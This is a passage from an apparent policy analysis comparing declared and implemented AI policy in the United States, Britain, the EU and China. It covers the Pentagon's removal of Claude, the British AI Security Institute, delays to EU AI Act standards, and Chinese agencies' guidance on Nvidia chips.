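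In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC story, attributes the missed target to the number of systems that contained Claude. It puts the delay at about two months, but the dates suggest five weeks at most.

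Michael called the transition "great" and said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, also said the change had not hampered operations. Michael carried out the policy and Sankar's company sells Maven to the department, so neither is a neutral judge of how well the replacements work. The BBC's report is better evidence that the removal happened.

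Civilian agencies, by contrast, did not need an exception to use Claude, because Judge Lin had blocked Trump's wider ban in March. The ban was still blocked when Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) appeared in April. In September Anthropic extended a government-wide offer of $1 per user until 31 October, according to Will's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (2026). The offer does not prove that anyone accepted it, but civilian officials clearly did not treat the company as forbidden, and the Commerce Department had renegotiated its testing agreement with Anthropic by May.

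Much less is known about the intelligence agencies. The removal order should have covered the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, but not the CIA, which is outside it. Michael's figure for the military's classified systems does not show whether either agency kept access under separate arrangements.

### Disagreement at the top

The government told the appeals court that Hegseth's department had reaffirmed Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk while the appeal was pending, according to MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic", and that the company was "back on the right side". Michael posted the next day that it was still a supply-chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

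Lutnick's reason was that Anthropic had "done what we asked". Commerce had wanted cooperation on releasing powerful models, which it got after the June export ban, while Hegseth wanted a contract term that he never got. Lutnick and Hegseth could therefore each judge the company consistently by his own department's demand, much as Allison's account of bargaining predicts. Anthropic had also given its co-founder Tom Brown a larger part in dealing with the White House, where Amodei had caused friction, but a more congenial negotiator could not settle a disagreement over autonomous weapons.

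Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent changed his position more. In early March he announced that his department would stop using Anthropic's products, in line with Trump's order. By June, worried about flaws in banks' software, he was pressing the Commerce Department to lift its ban, as was Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Neither is known to have asked Hegseth to give up his contract term.

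Trump signed the September accord with Anthropic and five other companies four days after the appeals court upheld the designation. He had earlier ordered every agency to drop the company, but now he welcomed it at the White House while his defense secretary completed its removal from military systems. The two policies are compatible, since a government can trust a company's safety commitments and still refuse its contract terms. But an official who had read only the February post would have thought the company was banned everywhere.

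### Transition, resistance or a change of mind

The record looks more like an ordinary change of supplier than resistance, though offices that wanted to keep Claude had a strong motive to resist. Resistance would probably have shown up as requests for open-ended waivers or continued use long after the deadline. A senior administration official had talked of an "orderly replacement" before the break, and Maven, where Claude mattered most in combat, moved before the remaining systems. The substitutes also needed security approval and technical work, and the department had taken months to add Grok to an unclassified website, so a five-week overrun is not unusual. Some offices may have quietly delayed the change, but they did not stop the policy.

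Anthropic's relations with Commerce, the Treasury and the White House improved because top officials changed their position. That change explains almost nothing about the military's use of Claude, because Hegseth and Michael kept the same position throughout. Their close attention probably helps explain the speed of the removal.

Legal limits caused the largest gap between declared and implemented policy. A district court blocked Trump's order to all agencies, and the government's lawyers abandoned Hegseth's claim that contractors could have no dealings with Anthropic. A win for Anthropic in the appeals court would remove the remaining designation and make it easier for contractors to use Claude on military work, but it would not require the department to buy Claude again.

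## The same gap in Britain, the European Union and China

Some causes of the American gaps seem specific to the United States, such as a president who bargains with export controls and a cost-cutting team that dismissed recent hires. Britain, the European Union (EU) and China make AI policy without these, so comparing them with the United States can help separate American causes from general ones. The comparison is rough because it adds only three systems and the evidence from China is thin.

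### Britain renames its institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within days of the American one, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Axios noted that the change followed a summit in Paris where Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Lutnick did not rename the American institute until June, so British ministers were not copying Washington, though they may have wanted to please it.

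The institute's work changed less than its new name suggested. In 2023 the government asked it to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, study their effects on society and the risk of people losing control of them, and share what it learned. In February 2025 ministers emphasized threats such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. They added a team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on studying criminal misuse, and said the institute would not rule on bias or free speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said its work would not change.

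He seems to have been largely right. In March 2025 the UK government opened the first grant fund under the new name, worth £5 million. It covered the misuse of AI and also the failure of critical systems, which is an ordinary safety subject. Ministers hoped the research would make the public more willing to use AI. In July 2026 the science and technology ministry, which runs the institute, reported that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, signed access agreements with the main developers and hired over 100 technical staff (DSIT, 2026). The ministry is judging its own work when it calls the institute the world's leading government body of its kind, but the figures do show that the institute grew after the change of name.

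DSIT allocated £66 million to the British institute for 2025/26, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. The American centre had $15 million with its temporary loan and $10 million without it, so the institute's allocation was 5.7 or 8.6 times as large. These ratios are compatible with two differing press reports. Transformer wrote that the institute had almost six times the centre's funding, while the Associated Press story on ABC News put the centre's budget at about an eighth of the British one.

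Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. It can therefore spend up to twice as much per employee, and some of that money probably goes to computing and research grants.

### Influence without legal powers

Neither the British institute nor the American centre can order a company to do anything, but Transformer found that the institute had more influence across its government. Three things probably explain this.

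- **Its people have access.** The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, became interim director. A worrying test result can reach the prime minister's office without passing through several departments.
- **Its ministry can act on some of the results.** In June 2025 the government moved responsibility for the cyber resilience of public services into DSIT, so the officials who test models and those who protect government systems now work in one department. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. In Washington, by contrast, Commerce tests models, Homeland Security defends civilian agencies' networks, and a White House office coordinates.
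- **Developers get something in return.** OpenAI and Anthropic both credited British testers with finding several weaknesses in models they released in 2026, which gives them a practical reason to keep granting early access.

British experience is also relevant to the argument in Washington in May 2026, when Commerce officials said that companies would stop volunteering their models if intelligence agencies ran the tests. The main developers signed agreements with the British institute despite its close ties to GCHQ. But the institute remains in a civilian ministry, so the agreements show only that companies accept a tester with ties to an intelligence agency, not that they would give their models to the agency itself.

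Transformer was arguing for a stronger American centre, so it had a reason to draw the contrast sharply. It gives no example of a company that delayed a release because of the British testers' findings. The institute's influence over other officials is better documented than its influence over developers.

Britain's clearest implementation gap concerns legislation. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out the government's plans for Parliament, the new Labour government said it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models. DSIT's review of its legislation in the year to March 2026 covers data, online safety and cybersecurity, but no AI bill. No agency is known to have obstructed one. Ministers control the parliamentary timetable and did not make time for an AI bill, so the gap looks like a change in their priorities rather than a failure by officials.

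### A European law that waited for its standards

The EU has no president who can issue orders to every agency, so its closest equivalent to a declared position is a law and its timetable. The AI Act, published in July 2024, imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices.

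The act states those duties in general terms. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the detailed technical standards. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) explains that a company following a "harmonised" standard, one listed in the EU's Official Journal, can presume it complies with the matching part of the law. Without such standards, a company must still meet the duties, but it has to work out how for itself, and a regulator may disagree with its approach.

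The Commission made its request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. Legislators did not finish the act until 2024, so the experts had about nine months after the law was published, and they missed the deadline. The Commission issued a new request in June 2025. The research service gives the new deadline as August 2025, but the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from the standards committee, gives it as August 2026. The later date is more plausible, because the committee presented it in September 2025 as still to come. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start that same month, so companies would have had no time to use the standards even if they had been delivered on time.

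The committee blamed the technical difficulty of the work and the time needed to reach agreement among experts from more than 20 countries, who represented companies, researchers, consumers and campaign groups. Strong public interest also slowed the work by bringing in many experts who had never drafted a standard.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public consultation on a draft went well, the bodies would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next edition. Bowen's reply to Pressman and Wildavsky similarly recommended merging some clearances and dropping others. These changes reduce outside scrutiny. The European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, has since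 asked for more openness in the process (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The first standard, on quality management, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) said it "changes everything", but companies could not rely on it for a legal presumption of compliance until the Commission had published a decision listing it. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, dates its adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October, three months later. The other standards, on subjects such as risk management and cybersecurity, were still unfinished in October.

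### Missing authorities

Member states were late too. Each of the 27 had until 2 August 2025 to name at least two kinds of authority, one to supervise AI systems on the market and one to approve the bodies that certify them. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of these appointments, found most states behind schedule a week before the deadline. By March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). On 17 June, nine states had named both authorities, twelve had partly done so and six had named none, according to the tracking site artificialintelligenceact.eu.

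Pressman and Wildavsky's arithmetic makes this less surprising. If each government had a 95% chance of acting on time, the chance that all 27 would do so would be about 25% (0.95²⁷). A late authority leaves only its own country without a supervisor, whereas a late standard holds up companies everywhere.

### How lateness became law

The EU dealt with the gap by postponing deadlines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties for high-risk AI would have started. In its preamble, legislators blamed delays in issuing standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities.

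| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
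| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | None | 2 December 2026 |

The sixteen-month postponement will also exempt many more systems, because the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its maker significantly changes the design after the start date. The maker of a recruitment tool released in November 2027 can therefore keep selling new copies for years without meeting the rules. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

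Late standards and incomplete national authorities made some postponement hard to avoid, but politics affected how long it was and what else went into the regulation. A company facing the duties on 2 August 2026 would have had no harmonised standard to rely on and, in many countries, no complete set of authorities to deal with. However, the regulation that postponed the duties also softens the duty to train staff in AI, moves machinery to separate rules and eases some requirements for smaller firms. None of these changes follows from a missing standard, and they fit a political aim of cutting costs for European business. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the act demands too much and that the changes are mostly cosmetic, so that Brussels only gained time.

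The Commission shares the responsibility. Legislators listed its delayed guidance among the causes, and it has still not asked for standards on general-purpose models. It directs the makers of those models to a code of practice, which does not give them the legal presumption that standards would. The gap between declared and implemented policy nearly closed on 27 July because the dates had moved. Only one standard was finished by then, and 18 of the 27 member states had still not named both authorities in June. The gap will reopen in December 2027 if the remaining standards are not ready.

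### Four Chinese agencies

Several agencies with different tasks share AI policy even in China, where government should be the most unified because the Communist Party's leaders can overrule any ministry.

- The Cyberspace Administration regulates online content, data and algorithms, and companies must register public chatbots with it. Its main concern is security, including political control.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees telecoms, electronics and chip makers, and wants them to grow.
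- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, drafts the five-year plans and steers investment, including in computing centres.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and writes rules on research ethics. It lost some of its functions in a reorganisation in 2023.

Their rules show some signs of bargaining. The Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on generative AI alone in April 2023. Seven agencies, including all four above, issued the final version in July. It was milder, exempting systems that developers do not offer to the public and making the demand for accurate training data less absolute. Companies had also commented on the draft, so these changes may not have come from the other agencies.

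### Instructions about Nvidia chips

China has had an implemented policy on Nvidia's chips but hardly any declared position. Its government did not announce a ban on buying them, yet companies behaved for long periods as though it had. Most of what outsiders know comes from Bloomberg, Reuters and Financial Times reports based on unnamed sources.

| Date | Reported action | Agency | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
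| July 2025 | Summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20 | Cyberspace Administration | Its own public statement |
| August 2025 | Urged companies to avoid the H20 | Cyberspace, industry and planning agencies | Anonymous sources (Bloomberg, Financial Times) |
| September 2025 | Told large companies to stop testing and ordering another chip made for China | Cyberspace Administration | Anonymous sources (Financial Times) |
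| November 2025 | Required new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips | Not identified | Anonymous sources (Reuters) |
| January 2026 | Told customs agents that the H200 could not enter, then approved a first batch about two weeks later | Customs, then not clearly identified | Anonymous sources (Reuters) |

Only one of the five reports rests on an official document, but they are believable as a group because Nvidia sold very few of the chips that Washington had licensed for China in that period. It is safe to conclude that officials discouraged purchases, but much less clear which agency made that decision or why.

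Each agency had a reason that matched its mission. The Cyberspace Administration spoke publicly about security, while the industry and planning agencies are responsible for making China less dependent on foreign chips. The leadership may also have wanted something to trade with Washington. The Financial Times reported another motive for the August guidance, which was anger at Lutnick's televised remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. All four motives could have played a part, but outsiders can't check them against an official explanation because the instruction was not published.

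Some Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, as seven Chinese buyers appeared in the American licences that Congress disclosed in November 2026. If the guidance was meant to end demand for Nvidia's products, it had not done so by then, but if officials wanted to control how many chips came in and when, they largely succeeded. China's reversal in January was as abrupt as any of Trump's, so sudden changes in chip policy are not only an American problem.

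### The AI law that keeps being promised

The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then replaced it in 2025 with a vaguer promise of legislative work on AI. The national legislature kept AI on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, but no official draft has appeared. In 2026 officials repeatedly promised faster progress.

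- The legislature's chairman, Zhao Leji, said that it would step up research on AI legislation during the year (MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions*).
- In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised to speed up legislative research, as Xinhua's *Minister* (2026) reported.
- In May the State Council's agenda for the year included faster work on a comprehensive law, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).
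- In July the planning agency pledged to advance the legislation, in MLex's *China targets AI infrastructure bottlenecks, pushes AI law under new 5-year plan* (2026).
- On 3 November the planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news outlet ifeng.

Unlike the chip guidance, these are public statements by named institutions, so the declared position is clear. The wording became firmer between March and May, when the promise moved from research to a comprehensive law. But officials can keep a promise to speed up research without publishing anything.

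There are two possible explanations for the delay. The first is that Chinese officials may not need a general law, because the Cyberspace Administration can regulate chatbots, deepfakes and algorithms through separate measures that it writes and amends quickly. Legislators also amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI, which supports innovation and calls for stronger oversight but creates no detailed duties. The second is that a general law would have to settle which agency leads. Scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a national AI office in their model law, which would take authority from some of the four agencies. No public record shows the agencies fighting over the draft, so the second explanation is a guess based on their interests.

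### Staff, mission and clearances compared

| | Staff | Agency mission | Clearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Export licensing unit lost nearly a fifth of its people; testing centre has $10 million a year | Measurement and growth at the testing centre's parent; security and trade pull against each other in export control | Many for rules and contested licences, few for a letter to one company |
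| Britain | Over 100 technical staff and £66 million | Security, shared with the cyber and intelligence officials who use its findings | Few, since the institute tests by agreement and compels nobody |
| European Union | Drafters new to the work; authorities missing in several states | Agreement among all interested parties | Many, in sequence for standards and across 27 governments for authorities |
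| China | Little public evidence | Security at one agency, industrial growth and self-reliance at others | Many for a law, few for private guidance |

Staff shortages are common but not inevitable. Britain gave a voluntary testing office enough money and people, and it became useful to companies and ministers without any legal power. The American centre's weakness therefore can't be blamed only on its lack of authority. Europe's shortage was partly a lack of experience. Legislators were worried enough to state in the preamble of the 2026 regulation that the Commission's AI Office needs enough permanent specialists. The understaffing seems more deliberate in the United States, where the government cut an office that the president's own export policy depended on, whereas the EU's problem was that governments were slow to set offices up.

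An agency's mission matters in all four systems, and the British case suggests that it can help as well as hinder. Britain's institute, which has "security" in its name and a former GCHQ official in charge, has aims that cyber and intelligence officials already share. The American testing centre sits in a department whose purpose is economic growth, and it has had to compete with security officials for the same work.

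The number of clearances a policy needs best explains how quickly it takes effect. European standards and a Chinese AI law both need agreement from many bodies, and both are years behind the first promises. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic and the Chinese guidance on chips needed very little agreement and took effect almost at once. Officials published neither, and both governments changed direction within weeks. A democracy and a one-party state thus used similar instruments to act fast, which suggests that skipping clearances appeals to governments in general.

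The governments differ more in how they handle a missed date. EU legislators passed a public amendment with new dates and reasons, so a company can look up when its duties begin. The Federal Trade Commission missed Trump's deadline for a policy statement, and the order stayed as it was. Chinese officials have mostly avoided the problem because they have reportedly promised an AI law without giving a date for a draft.
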